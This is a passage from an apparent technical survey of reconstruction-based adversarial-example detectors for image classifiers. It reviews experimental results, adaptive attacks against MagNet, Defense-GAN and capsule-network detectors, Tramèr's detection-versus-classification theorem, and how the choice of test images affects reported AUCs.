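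DeepFool is nevertheless the easiest of the seven attacks to undo. The classifier labels 98.2% of DeepFool images correctly after reconstruction, compared with 90.0% for FGSM and 88.1% for AutoAttack. The elastic-net attack ranks fifth at 95.8%, just behind PGD.

These AUCs do not show that a diffusion model detects attacks better than a GAN. The experiments use MNIST and KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters in the same format, and Defense-GAN already had an AUC of 0.999 for FGSM at ε = 0.3 on MNIST. A more revealing test would compare both generators on the same images, using faint attacks or colour photographs.

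The search is also unfinished after five rounds, so the score partly measures how quickly the model can approach an image. Silva and colleagues say that clean images are easier to reach because the diffusion model and the classifier learned from the same data. If so, an unusual clean image should also be hard to reach. The denoising steps add random noise in every round, so the same image can get different scores on different runs.

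### Larger images and vision-language models

Copying clean images accurately becomes a problem again with larger photographs. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) argues that diffusion purifiers pull an unfamiliar photograph towards the nearest pictures in their training data, even when the classifier would have recognised the original. On ImageNet, the diffusion purifiers it tested scored lower on image quality than its own non-diffusion purifier. One of the measures was the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which falls as the mean squared error between pixels rises. The paper is about purification, but the same effect in a detector would raise the scores of clean images and require a higher threshold.

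Recent detectors for vision-language models, which describe images or answer questions about them, avoid the problem by not comparing pixels. In *MirrorCheck*, Fares, Ziu and colleagues (2024) have the model under attack describe the suspect image, give the description to a text-to-image diffusion model, and compare the new picture with the original. If an attack has made the model describe a dog as a lorry, the new picture will show a lorry and so differ from the original.

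Two pictures that fit the same caption can differ in every pixel, so squared error would be useless here. Fares and colleagues instead pass both pictures through image encoders, networks that summarise the content of a picture as a list of numbers, and compute the cosine of the angle between the two lists. If the similarity is low, the detector flags the input as adversarial. The new picture is generated from the caption alone, so the perturbation can affect it only by changing the caption.

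With ten encoders and the smallest amount of random noise in their parameters, the average similarity for the captioning model BLIP-2 was 0.67 for clean images and 0.40 for images from one attack, and the detector was about 93% accurate. For the question-answering model LLaVA under another attack, the averages were closer, at 0.71 for clean images and 0.60 for attacked ones, and accuracy fell to 84.5%. Across all models and attacks, including older attacks on image classifiers, accuracy ranged from 65% to 99%.

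Fares and colleagues measure these accuracies at a favourable threshold, the point on the ROC curve where TPR − FPR is largest. Finding that point requires attacked images, whereas Meng set the threshold using only clean ones. If half the test images are attacked, accuracy equals (1 + TPR − FPR)/2, so an accuracy of 93% could mean catching 93% of attacks while flagging 7% of clean images. That false alarm rate is far higher than MagNet's.

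The newest work also drops the reconstruction. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) uses CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. The detector learns the pattern of similarities between clean images and a set of text prompts, then flags images that deviate from it. It runs each image through CLIP once and needs no search and no information about the classifier or the attack.

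Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, build a richer profile from such similarities. It includes how the responses to different prompts relate to one another and how stable they are when the image changes slightly. A small classifier is then trained to distinguish the profiles of attacked images from those of clean ones. They report strong detection of the attacks used in training and "substantial performance" on others. The profile also outperformed the detectors they tested that are based on the geometry of the model's internal representations. Because the classifier is trained on attacked images, its result on unfamiliar attacks is the fairer comparison with reconstruction detectors, which are trained without attacked images.

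### Pixel error against other signals

Most of these systems combine several changes, so it is hard to tell what pixel error contributes. Two experiments on CIFAR-10 isolate its contribution better.

In the class-conditional GAN study, Wang and colleagues got two different detectors out of one trained GAN. The generator's reconstruction error was no better than chance on colour photographs. The judging network D gives the probability D(x) that an image is real and a probability p(c | x) for each class c. With c set to the label that the classifier chose, the second detector flags an image if

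log D(x) + log p(c | x)

is too low. An image scores badly if it looks artificial, or if it looks like something other than its label. The table gives the average TPR over false positive rates below 20%, at which random flagging would score 10%.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Reconstruction error | Judging network | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, high confidence | 9% | 94% | 90% |
| Carlini-Wagner, low confidence | 13% | 95% | 91% |
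| FGSM, ε = 0.05 | 10% | 91% | 81% |

Adding the reconstruction error made the detector worse, though on MNIST it changed the result by at most about two points. The discriminator also takes much less computation, since it needs one pass while the generator needs around 300 gradient steps per digit. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes, the discriminator averaged 75% to 79%.

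Wang and colleagues compared their method with Defense-GAN by how often each recovered the correct label, rather than by detection. On the same CIFAR-10 attacks, Defense-GAN labelled only 21% of the images correctly, while the judging network labelled 83% correctly. The GAN had therefore learned much about colour photographs that its reconstruction error did not reflect.

In *Self-Supervised Adversarial Example Detection by Disentangled Representation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) kept squared pixel error as the score but changed the decoder's input. Their baseline is an autoencoder like MagNet's, which decodes a compressed version of the image. A second type of detector decodes only the classifier's raw class scores. Their own detector, DRR, decodes a compressed version of the image together with those class scores.

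DRR's decoder learns to copy an image when it gets that image's own class scores. When it gets the class scores of a different image, a penalty pushes its output away from the faithful copy, up to a set distance. Training therefore includes cases that resemble successful attacks, such as a cat image with the class scores of a dog, but no actual adversarial images.

| Attack | Pixel autoencoder | Decoder with class scores only | DRR |
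|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD, ε = 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM, ε = 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.998 |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.998 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| MNIST, FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The autoencoder's AUC of 0.07 means that it copied attacked digits better than clean ones in 93% of pairs, whereas Defense-GAN had an AUC of 0.91 at the same ε. Zhang and colleagues compressed each digit to four numbers, which may have made the autoencoder's copies of clean digits so poor that their errors were uninformative. Flagging low errors instead of high ones would raise this AUC to 0.93 but lower the one for the Carlini-Wagner attack from 0.72 to 0.28. The baseline therefore represents pixel autoencoders poorly on digits but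 better on CIFAR-10, where Wang and colleagues found the same failure with a different model.

DRR's near-perfect scores on CIFAR-10 should also be read with some caution. The classifier mislabels 13% of clean CIFAR-10 images, which therefore also have mismatched class scores. If DRR could not distinguish these images from attacks but separated all the others perfectly, its AUC would be about 0.93. A result above 0.99 means that either the test excluded such images or DRR responds to something besides a wrong label, such as an unusual pattern of class scores.

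Even with that doubt, the comparison indicates that squared pixel error isn't what fails on colour photographs, because it works well in DRR. The measure needs a model that reconstructs clean images closely but does badly on images the classifier gets wrong. A plain autoencoder can do the first and still fail at the second, because nothing stops it from copying the perturbation. Wang and colleagues' generator was given the predicted label but didn't reconstruct clean images closely enough.

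*MixDefense* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2021) uses an encoder to capture the details of the image and a generator to rebuild it as a member of the class that the classifier chose. It replaces pixel error with a distance learned by a network, which trains on clean images and their reconstructions. The network learns to place reconstructions made with the right label near the original and those made with a wrong label far from it. On test sets that were half clean and half attacked, the detector's accuracy averaged above 90% for small perturbations.

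Yang and colleagues detect large perturbations without a generative model. They filter the image to suppress its content, measure the remaining noise, and set the threshold using randomly corrupted images. This test was right at least 97% of the time once the perturbation was large enough. Reconstruction detectors may therefore succeed against heavy FGSM attacks largely because they detect noise, which a filter can do in a fraction of the time.

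## Experiments with attackers who aim at the detector

Most of the attackers in the experiments so far ignored the detector. An attacker who knows about it tries to get a wrong label, change the image only slightly, and keep the reconstruction error below the alarm threshold. These goals can conflict, because a perturbation that fools the classifier usually increases the error. How well a detector protects the classifier depends on how often an attacker can achieve all three goals at once.

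### Why a curve for a fixed attack is not enough

An ROC curve is computed from two fixed lists of scores, one for clean images and one for attacked images. The clean images don't depend on the detector, but an attacker can choose the attacked images after learning how the detector scores them.

In the hand-drawn example, the attacked images had errors of 5, 7, 8, 10 and 12, and a threshold of 6.5 caught four of the five. Suppose the attacker learns the threshold and lowers the four largest errors to 6.4 while keeping the wrong labels. The detector now catches none of the attacks, but the AUC falls only from 0.84 to 0.76 because 6.4 is still larger than four of the five clean errors. On a curve drawn from the new images, a threshold of 6.2 catches four of the five attacks with no additional false alarms, but the attacker could respond by lowering the errors to 6.1. To measure the detector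 against this attacker, the curve must be drawn with a new attack for every threshold, and its TPR at each FPR must be the lowest that any permitted attack can produce.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, require an adaptive attack to come after the defender has fully specified the defence. They recommend running several attacks and counting only the most successful one for each image. They also point out that one successful attack shows that a defence can fail, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. If an adaptive attack fails, the detector may be good or the attacker may have searched badly.

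A detector can perform far worse against an adaptive attack than against a fixed one. Qin and colleagues mention a statistical detector from 2019 whose TPR on CIFAR-10 was 99% until later attackers reduced it to less than 2%. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* examined ten detectors and concluded that the properties people had thought were intrinsic to adversarial examples are not.

### MagNet

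Meng designed MagNet to withstand an attacker who knows the classifier and the type of defence but not the trained autoencoders. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, took this attacker's position. They trained their own autoencoders, altered images to get past these copies, and then submitted the images to a separately trained MagNet. This works because an image that fools one model often fools another trained for the same task. They attacked the first 1,000 test images of each dataset and chose the wrong label to aim for at random.

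| Dataset | Defence | Success rate | Mean L2 length of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 100% | 1.64 |
| MNIST | MagNet | 99% | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 100% | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | MagNet | 100% | 0.45 |

Meng found that MagNet stopped 99.5% of Carlini-Wagner L2 attacks on MNIST when the attacker ignored it. It stopped about 1% when the attacker took it into account. That attacker had to make larger changes to the images, by 37% on MNIST and 50% on CIFAR-10, but the changes were still small. On MNIST their L2 length was 2.25, which is about 5 when squared, compared with a squared length of 71 for a full FGSM step at ε = 0.3.

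The result also weakens the case for picking an autoencoder at random. Autoencoders trained on the same data for the same purpose evidently share weaknesses, so an attack that works on many of them tends to work on another. Carlini and Wagner therefore advise researchers who assume that the attacker lacks a defence's parameters to test the defence with attacks made on a copy of it. Many papers instead use attacks made on an undefended classifier, which is a much weaker test.

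Meng's published code did not include the CIFAR-10 version, so Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild it from the paper's description, which is a small caveat to the CIFAR-10 figures.

They also attacked APE-GAN, a network trained like a GAN to turn attacked images back into clean ones. The attack succeeded every time. The reconstructions were farther from the original images than the attacked images were, at a mean distance of 5.8 compared with 4.3. Reconstruction also made the faint lines added by the attack more pronounced. A generative model can therefore amplify a perturbation as well as remove or copy it. Amplification might help a detector, because it makes the reconstruction differ from the input, but APE-GAN only purifies images and does not detect attacks.

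### Rebuilding the image as the predicted class

Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018), in *DARCCC*, tried to make a low reconstruction error harder to achieve by rebuilding each image as a member of the class that the classifier predicts. Their classifier is a capsule network, which outputs a list of numbers for each class, called a capsule, instead of the single number per class that an ordinary classifier outputs. The capsule represents whether the class is present and what this example of it looks like. A second network redraws the image from the predicted class's capsule alone.

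As in Wang and colleagues' class-conditional GAN, a wrong label should lead to a large reconstruction error. This detector requires only that attacked images look unlike typical members of the class that the classifier chose, so it can work even if those images lie on the manifold of natural images.

Qin and colleagues, who include the same three researchers, compared the capsule network with two convolutional networks that have the same number of parameters and similar accuracy on clean images. CNN+CR reconstructs the image from only the hidden units that belong to the predicted class, while CNN+R uses the whole hidden layer regardless of the predicted class. Each detector flags an image if its L2 distance from the reconstruction is above a threshold set for a false positive rate of 5%.

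On MNIST, standard PGD with ε = 0.3 and a chosen wrong label fooled the three classifiers 86% to 100% of the time, but no attack went undetected. The Carlini-Wagner attack had a higher undetected rate, the share of attempts that both fool the classifier and escape detection: 2% for the capsule network, 8% for CNN+CR and 47% for CNN+R. On the colour photographs of SVHN, the same attack had an undetected rate of at least 90% against all three networks. The detectors were therefore weak on colour images even against an attack that was not designed to evade them.

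Qin and colleagues then designed an adaptive version of PGD that optimizes for both a wrong label and a low reconstruction error. They chose the balance between the two goals that produced the highest undetected rate. Each cell in the table gives the undetected rate for standard PGD, followed by the rate for the adaptive version.

| Dataset and attacker's goal | Capsule network | CNN+CR | CNN+R |
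|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, chosen label | 0% → 33.7% | 0% → 68.1% | 0% → 71.2% |
| MNIST, any wrong label | 0% → 37.9% | 0% → 87.7% | 0% → 70.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, chosen label | 10% → 29.8% | 28% → 72.0% | 19% → 88.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, any wrong label | 51% → 75.5% | 24% → 86.0% | 34% → 90.0% |
| SVHN, chosen label | 46% → 79.2% | 90% → 97.9% | 86% → 99.3% |
| SVHN, any wrong label | 68% → 97.5% | 89% → 99.5% | 92% → 99.9% |

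(For CNN+CR on Fashion-MNIST with a chosen label, the paper gives both 72.0% and 84.4%. The higher figure is probably a copying error, since it matches the entry for a different attack.)

The detector had missed no attacks on MNIST, but it missed between a third and nearly nine tenths of all attempts when attackers aimed at it, with the same threshold and the same cap on the size of the change.

Qin and colleagues emphasise that the adaptive attack fools the classifier less often than the standard one. The drop is large for the capsule network on MNIST, where the attack's success rate at producing the chosen label fell from 86% to 51%. In most other cases, the rate fell only slightly, if at all. It fell from 84% to 82% for the capsule network on SVHN and from 100% to 95.5% for CNN+R on MNIST, and rose from 95% to 98.6% for CNN+CR on MNIST.

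The capsule network's advantage on MNIST also comes partly from its classifier rather than its detector. Of all adaptive attacks aimed at a chosen label, 33.7% both produced that label and escaped detection on the capsule network, compared with 71.2% on CNN+R. Among only the attacks that produced the chosen label, the gap between the detectors was smaller: the capsule network's missed 66% and CNN+R's missed 75%. The capsule network's detector did relatively better when any wrong label counted as a success, missing 43% of the successful attacks compared with 74% for CNN+R.

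Restricting the reconstruction to the predicted class did not always help the convolutional networks. CNN+CR did slightly better than CNN+R on MNIST when the attacker needed a particular label, but worse when any wrong label would do. Perhaps an attacker who can choose any wrong label can pick a class whose reconstruction resembles the input.

The adaptive attack was much weaker when the attacker knew only the network's architecture and had to attack a separately trained copy. When the attacks aimed for a chosen label on MNIST, the undetected rate was 1.0% for the capsule network, 11.0% for CNN+CR and 4.8% for CNN+R. MagNet had failed almost completely against an attacker in a similar position, but Carlini and Wagner designed each of those attacks to work on many copies at once and did not cap the size of the change. Qin and colleagues used a single copy and a cap, so the low rates could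 reflect a weaker attack as much as a better detector.

### Are the undetected images still adversarial?

Qin and colleagues reply that many of the images that escaped detection by the capsule network were no longer adversarial, because they had come to resemble the target class. They show a random sample of house numbers that the attack made the network classify as zeros, and many of them look like zeros to a person. They suggest that a detector may be behaving correctly when it accepts an image that a person would also read as a zero.

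Their other evidence is that, on Fashion-MNIST, an attack's success against the capsule network depended heavily on how similar the original and target classes look, while its success against the convolutional networks did not. Frosst and colleagues had found something similar when they tried to make the capsule network label other clothes as trousers. The successful images resembled trousers, and the attack never succeeded on a shoe.

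The reply is partly right, because if an attack really does turn an 8 into a 0, the classifier's label is correct for the new image. But neither paper asks people to label the images to measure how often this happens, so it is unclear how much of the 33.7% on MNIST or the 97.5% on SVHN to discount. The reply also hardly applies to the convolutional networks, where Qin and colleagues say the effect is rare. And an attacker may not care whether the result counts as adversarial if a small change to a real house number makes a system accept a different one.

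Frosst and colleagues had written earlier that, with the capsule network, an attacker who put enough weight on the reconstruction error to avoid detection often could not get the desired label. The later undetected rates show that an attacker can often do both, especially on colour images.

Qin and colleagues also doubt that the method would work on complex photographs, because two pictures with similar content can be far apart in L2 distance, and it makes little sense to redraw a whole scene from a description of one object in it. They did run the adaptive attack on CIFAR-10 with a deeper reconstruction network, and using only the predicted class's capsule gave better detection than using all the capsules.

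### Attacks on Defense-GAN's purification

Gradients computed through all the steps of Defense-GAN's search are of little use to an attacker. Athalye and colleagues call these obfuscated gradients and argue that they stop particular attacks without making the classifier robust.

One sign of the problem is that an attack with no limit on its size fails. Such an attack could replace the digit with another, so it should always succeed. Yet the unlimited white-box attack in the original Defense-GAN experiments fooled the most vulnerable model only 30% of the time. Another sign is that black-box attacks do more damage than white-box ones, as they did there.

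Athalye and colleagues attacked Defense-GAN on MNIST in two ways. For the first, they assumed a perfect version that always finds the nearest image in the generator's range. They searched that range for misclassified images and found one close to every digit they attacked. The average L2 distance from the original digit was about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for attacks on the undefended classifier. A perfect search would return these images unchanged, so the classifier would still mislabel them and their reconstruction error would be zero.

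These images did not fool the real Defense-GAN. Its search is imperfect and returns a slightly different image, and the difference often undoes the attack. Athalye and colleagues then designed a second attack that accounted for the imperfect search and reduced purification accuracy to 55%.

Jalal and colleagues reduced accuracy further, to 3%, with the same limit on the size of the change and the same search settings. With the settings recommended by the original Defense-GAN paper, accuracy was 5%. That paper had claimed about 96%.

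The figures of 55%, 3% and 5% all describe purification, and none is a detection rate. But Jalal and colleagues took their attacked images directly from the generator, so every image lies in its range. Such images tend to have lower reconstruction errors than real digits, so most would probably evade the detector too.

Jalal and colleagues also describe a defence that combines purification with detection. It rejects an image that is η or more from its reconstruction, and otherwise classifies the reconstruction. Suppose the attacker can move a clean image by at most ε, and the defence accepts both the clean image and the attacked one. Each image is then within η of its reconstruction, so the two reconstructions are at most 2η + ε apart.

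The alarm thus limits the attacker to pairs of generated images that lie close together. This does not stop the attack, because the classifier gives different labels to the two images in some of these pairs. An attack that searches for such pairs reduced the accuracy of this defence to 0%. The attacker in this test is stronger than a real one, because neither image in the pair has to be close to a real picture.

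The same pairs can improve the classifier. Adversarial training includes attacked images in a classifier's training data so that it learns to label them correctly. When Jalal and colleagues added their pairs to ordinary adversarial training on MNIST, accuracy under attacks of L2 length up to 1.5 rose to 96.3%, from a previous best of 91.9%.

### A test of Defense-GAN's alarm

Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018), in *Stochastic Substitute Training*, tested the detector. They trained a generator with the published Defense-GAN code and used the usual search settings. They set the threshold at 0.0536, the largest reconstruction error among the clean test digits that the system classified correctly.

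They designed their attacks on a separately trained classifier and checked them against the complete defence. Because the search can give different results each time, they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the system three times in a row. All 100 attacks succeeded. The average reconstruction error was 0.0157 and the largest was 0.0431, so the detector flagged none of them. The changes to the images were fairly large, with a mean L2 length of 3.23, compared with 1.25 for a standard attack on an undefended classifier in the same paper.

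However, the threshold was lenient enough to accept all 9,713 clean digits that the system classified correctly, whereas Qin and colleagues allowed 5% false alarms. If one clean image in 9,713 exceeded the threshold, even a fairly good detector, with an AUC of 0.85, would catch only about 1% of attacks under the normal model with equal spreads.

A stricter threshold might have caught many of these attacks. If the errors are averages per pixel, as their size suggests, the attacked digits had a mean error of about 12 when summed over all pixels. Bora and colleagues measured a mean of 3.9 for clean digits, although with a different generator.

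However, the attacker in this test did not know about the alarm or try to lower the score. An attacker who did could probably get it well below 12. It is still unknown how the alarm would perform against such an attacker at an FPR of 1% or 5%, but the evidence from MagNet, the capsule networks and the images inside the generator's range suggests that it would do poorly.

### Detectors of AI-generated images

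The latest experiments on attacking reconstruction error come from a different task, telling AI-generated images from real photographs. In that task a low error is suspicious, so an attacker has to raise the error to pass off a generated image as a photograph. This is probably easier than attacking a classifier protected by a detector, which requires changing the label while keeping the error low. Detector failures in the first task show how far a small perturbation can move the reconstruction error, but they do not prove that detectors would fail in the second.

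*Robustness in AI-Generated Detection* reports that reconstruction makes detection more robust. It uses DIRE, a detector that copies each image with a diffusion model and trains a classifier on the pixel differences between the two. On five collections of real or generated faces, PGD attacks reduced the accuracy of two ordinary classifiers to zero, while DIRE kept 39% to 99.7%. With adversarial training, DIRE kept about 99.9% or more on all five. DIRE was much less reliable on collections left out of its training, where its accuracy under attack ranged from 0.8% to 95% without adversarial training.

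The attack may have been too weak to test DIRE properly. The paper's training algorithm computes the PGD perturbation from the classifier's gradient before passing the image through the diffusion model. If the tests used the same procedure, the attack did not take the reconstruction into account. A test on selfies also suggests that the attack was weak, because DIRE judged 40% of attacked images correctly but only 26% of clean ones.

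Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Fragile Reconstruction*, attacked DIRE through the whole process, including the reconstruction. They did the same to LaRE², which measures the error in a diffusion model's compressed representation of the image, and to AEROBLADE, which needs only the autoencoder that does the compressing. They tested each detector on four generators, with 5,000 generated images and 5,000 photographs for each. At ε = 8/255, the attack reversed almost every decision, and accuracy fell to nearly zero in every case, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

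An attacker who knew neither the detection method nor the generator used to train the detector could still reduce its accuracy to about 50%. This attack made the detector put nearly all images into the same class instead of reversing its decisions, and a detector that does this is right half the time on a balanced test set.

Adversarial training did not make DIRE robust in this study. Its accuracy under attack was 0% for three of the generators and 3.4% for the fourth, compared with about 99.9% in the 2025 study. The attack may not explain the whole difference, because the 2025 study's main tests used faces and this study used varied photographs from ImageNet. Adversarial training helped LaRE² more, with accuracies of 23% to 39% for three generators and 90% for the fourth, FLUX.

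Jiang and colleagues explain the difference by comparing how much the attack changes each detector's signal with the size of that signal. The attack changed DIRE's map of pixel differences by about 90% of its magnitude, because the original differences are so small that even a faint perturbation overwhelms them. The relative change was smaller for LaRE², and smallest where adversarial training worked best. A detector whose model reconstructs images very closely may therefore work well under normal conditions and still be easy to attack.

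In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) studied three detectors, AEROBLADE and its refinements HFI and RDD. These detectors threshold the reconstruction error directly, without a trained classifier, which makes them closer to the alarms in MagNet and Defense-GAN. Perturbations of only 3/255 or 4/255 per pixel generally lowered the AUC to 0.5 or below, meaning that generated images no longer tended to have smaller errors than photographs.

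The attacker did not need to know which detector was in use. Demchenko and colleagues made one set of attacked images by raising the error and tested all three detectors on it. Attacks made on one autoencoder also worked against detectors that used another. The experiments used only 300 generated images and 100 photographs, but the effect was large and consistent.

Besides the pixel error, RDD can measure how well a diffusion model handles the compressed version of the image, and this second score responded to the attack in the opposite way. In a test on 100 images, it was nearly useless on clean inputs but became better at identifying generated images as the perturbation grew. Demchenko and colleagues attribute this to the attack pushing the image away from what the diffusion model has learned. Adding the second score significantly weakened one of their two attacks but helped much less against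 the other. They did not test an attack aimed at both scores at once, which an adaptive attacker would try next.

### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detection is closer in difficulty to classification than it seems, even though the defender only has to notice that something is wrong and need not recover the right label.

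The theorem treats the classifier and the alarm as one system that either labels an image or rejects it. The system is robust on a clean image if it labels that image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every image within distance ε of it. A system that rejects everything is therefore not robust. Tramèr shows that any system robust at distance ε can be turned into a classifier that has no alarm and is at least as robust at distance ε/2.

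Suppose the new classifier receives an image that an attacker has moved by at most ε/2. If the original system accepts the image, the new classifier returns the system's label. If the system rejects the image, the new classifier searches all images within ε/2 of it for one that the system accepts, and returns the system's label for that one.

At least one such image must exist, because the system accepts the clean original, which is within ε/2 of the attacked image. The search may find a different image, but that image is also within ε/2 of the attacked one, so it is within ε of the clean original. The system correctly labels every image it accepts within that distance, so the new classifier gets the right answer.

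Conversely, a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at distance ε by rejecting any image within ε/2 of one that the classifier labels differently. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

The conversion is impractical because it requires searching every image within a certain distance, which is intractable for a neural network. A fast robust detector could therefore exist even if no fast robust classifier does. But the conversion needs no extra training data, and Tramèr cites growing evidence that a lack of data limits the robustness of classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. He concludes that a claim of robust detection should be as surprising as the corresponding claim of robust classification at half the distance.

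For example, suppose a paper claims that its detector and classifier together handle 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under any attack with ε = 8/255. This implies that a classifier with 90% accuracy under attacks with ε = 4/255 exists, although it would be too slow to be practical. When Tramèr wrote, the best result at that distance without extra data was about 79%. He applied the same check to 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. None of the papers had claimed such a breakthrough, and later attacks broke many of the detectors completely.

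Proven guarantees are consistent with the theorem. The best certified detector on CIFAR-10 had an error within 3 percentage points of the error that Tramèr's conversion would give if applied to the best certified classifier.

The theorem concerns the worst possible attack, so it does not contradict an AUC of 0.999 against FGSM. It matters when someone takes such a result as evidence of security. Qin and colleagues' capsule network let no standard PGD attack through on MNIST at ε = 0.3, and it rejected or mislabelled about 6% of clean digits. If it had stopped every attack at that ε, the theorem would have implied a classifier that gets about 94% of digits right at ε = 0.15, but the adaptive attack showed that it did not stop them all.

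The theorem is less discouraging for MNIST than for colour photographs, because digit classifiers are fairly robust. Jalal and colleagues' classifier kept 96.3% accuracy against perturbations with an L2 length of 1.5. If that figure holds against every attack, a slow detector exists that is robust on the same share of digits at a length of 3. The average attack on MagNet needed a length of 2.25. But this detector would search for nearby images with different labels instead of using reconstruction error.

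## How the choice of test images shapes the curve

Two teams can honestly report very different AUCs for the same detector if they count different attacks as positives or compare them with different harmless images.

### Attacks that fail

Samangouei and colleagues counted every attacked digit as a positive in their detection test, whether or not the attack fooled the classifier. Between 21% and 81% of attacked digits failed to fool their undefended classifiers, but the detection test used a different classifier, so readers cannot tell how many of its positives were failed attacks.

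Other researchers exclude failed attacks from their test images. In *MEAD*, Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022) discard every attacked image that does not fool the classifier. In *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, Kherchouche, Fezza and Hamidouche (2021) keep only the successful attacks and their clean originals. *Learning to Verify* (2026) keeps 1,000 successful attacks for each evaluation.

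The ten images from the hand-drawn curve show how much this can matter. Suppose the clean errors of 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9 come from five digits, their attacked copies have errors of 5, 7, 8, 10 and 12 in the same order, and two of the five attacks fail. The failed attacks could be on the two neatest digits (clean errors of 2 and 3) or the two oddest (6 and 9).

| Images counted | AUC if the neatest two fail | AUC if the oddest two fail |
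|---|---|---|
| All attacked and all clean images | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Successful attacks and all clean images | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Successful attacks and their own clean originals | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The AUC ranges from 0.73 to 1 even though the detector and its ten scores stay the same. In the right-hand column, the second rule lowers the AUC because it removes the attacked copies of the two odd digits but keeps the originals, which can still cause false alarms. The third rule removes the originals too, so the detector looks perfect. Real tests are probably closer to the left-hand column, since an oddly written digit should be easier to turn into a different digit.

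Whether to count failed attacks depends on the detector's purpose. A failed attack still shows that someone is attacking, so a defender who wants to identify attackers should count it, but one who only wants to prevent wrong labels gains nothing from detecting it. A full FGSM step at ε = 0.3 is easy to detect whether or not it works, so counting failed attacks can make a detector appear to prevent harm that would never have happened.

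The rule should matter more for detectors that compare the classifier's predictions before and after reconstruction, because a failed attack often leaves the prediction nearly unchanged and so gets a low score. Readers can at least estimate the number of failures if a paper reports the classifier's accuracy on both clean and attacked images, as *GraphRectify* (2026) does.

Dropping failed attacks can also make a harder test look easier. Granese and colleagues attack each image using four different measures of how badly the classifier errs, and count the image as detected only if the detector catches every version that fools the classifier. For the smallest L2 perturbations on MNIST, MagNet's AUC was 0.643 on this combined test and 0.630 on one of the four versions alone, even though the combined test has the stricter criterion. An image whose attack fails under one measure drops out of that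 measure's test. It stays in the combined test if another version succeeds, and it raises the AUC there if the detector catches all the successful versions.

### Noise and harmless changes

The Defense-GAN experiments did not include noisy images as a control. An experimenter can make these by raising or lowering each pixel by ε at random, which gives the noise the same L∞ norm as a full FGSM step and, before clipping, the same L2 norm. The experimenter can then draw a second ROC curve with the noisy images as negatives and the attacked images as positives.

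Under the flat-range model, the two curves could differ greatly. Random noise at ε = 0.1 adds about 6.8 to a digit's error, while an attack that points entirely away from the range adds about 7.8. With a spread of 5, the AUC is 0.87 for attacked against clean digits but only 0.56 for attacked against noisy digits. Nearly all of the detector's apparent ability to detect attacks would then be sensitivity to noise.

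*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* describes a detector by Hendrycks and Gimpel that used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of images varies most and least. Attacked digits had unusually large values in the directions where clean digits hardly vary. These directions correspond mainly to border pixels, which are almost always exactly black in MNIST but slightly brighter after an attack. Testing the detector on clean digits with random noise added would have revealed this flaw. The same method found no difference between clean and attacked images on CIFAR-10, and an attacker could defeat it on MNIST by leaving the border unchanged. A generator trained on MNIST also learns to make the border black, so reconstruction detectors may work on digits partly for the same reason.

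As a different kind of control, Qin and colleagues tested their detectors on Corrupted MNIST, a set of digits with natural corruptions that do not seem to affect how well people read them. They used the usual threshold, which gives a false positive rate of 5% on clean images. The table shows some of the results for the capsule network.

| Change to the digits | Mislabelled | Mislabelled and not flagged |
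|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Dotted line drawn across | 4.3% | 0.0% |
| Rotation | 6.5% | 2.2% |
| Gaussian blur | 10.3% | 4.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 12.1% | 0.0% |
| Fog | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| Black and white swapped | 91.0% | 0.0% |

The detector is clearly useful on foggy digits. The classifier mislabels more than four fifths of them, and the detector flags nearly all of those errors. It is less useful on blurred digits, where it misses about 40% of the errors.

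The dotted line is harder to judge because the classifier still reads 957 of every 1,000 such digits correctly, and the table does not show how many of those the detector flags. A detector that flagged every digit with a dotted line through it would also have an undetected rate of zero, but it would reject 957 correct answers to prevent 43 wrong ones. Whether flagging a correctly read digit counts as a false alarm depends on the detector's purpose. Someone who wants warning of unfamiliar input may welcome the flag, while someone who investigates each alarm as a possible attack will waste time on images that nobody has tampered with. A test of corruption should therefore report the share of images flagged separately for those the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong.

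Adding such images to the negatives lowers the AUC. Suppose noisy copies of the five digits in the example have the same reconstruction errors as the attacked copies. The AUC is 0.84 against the clean digits and 0.5 against the noisy ones, so it is 0.67 against all ten. A paper that tests only on clean images would report 0.84.

### Weak and strong attacks in one curve

The same averaging applies to positives. If several groups of attacked images share one set of clean images and one detector, the AUC for all of them together is

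pooled AUC = w₁ × AUC₁ + w₂ × AUC₂ + …

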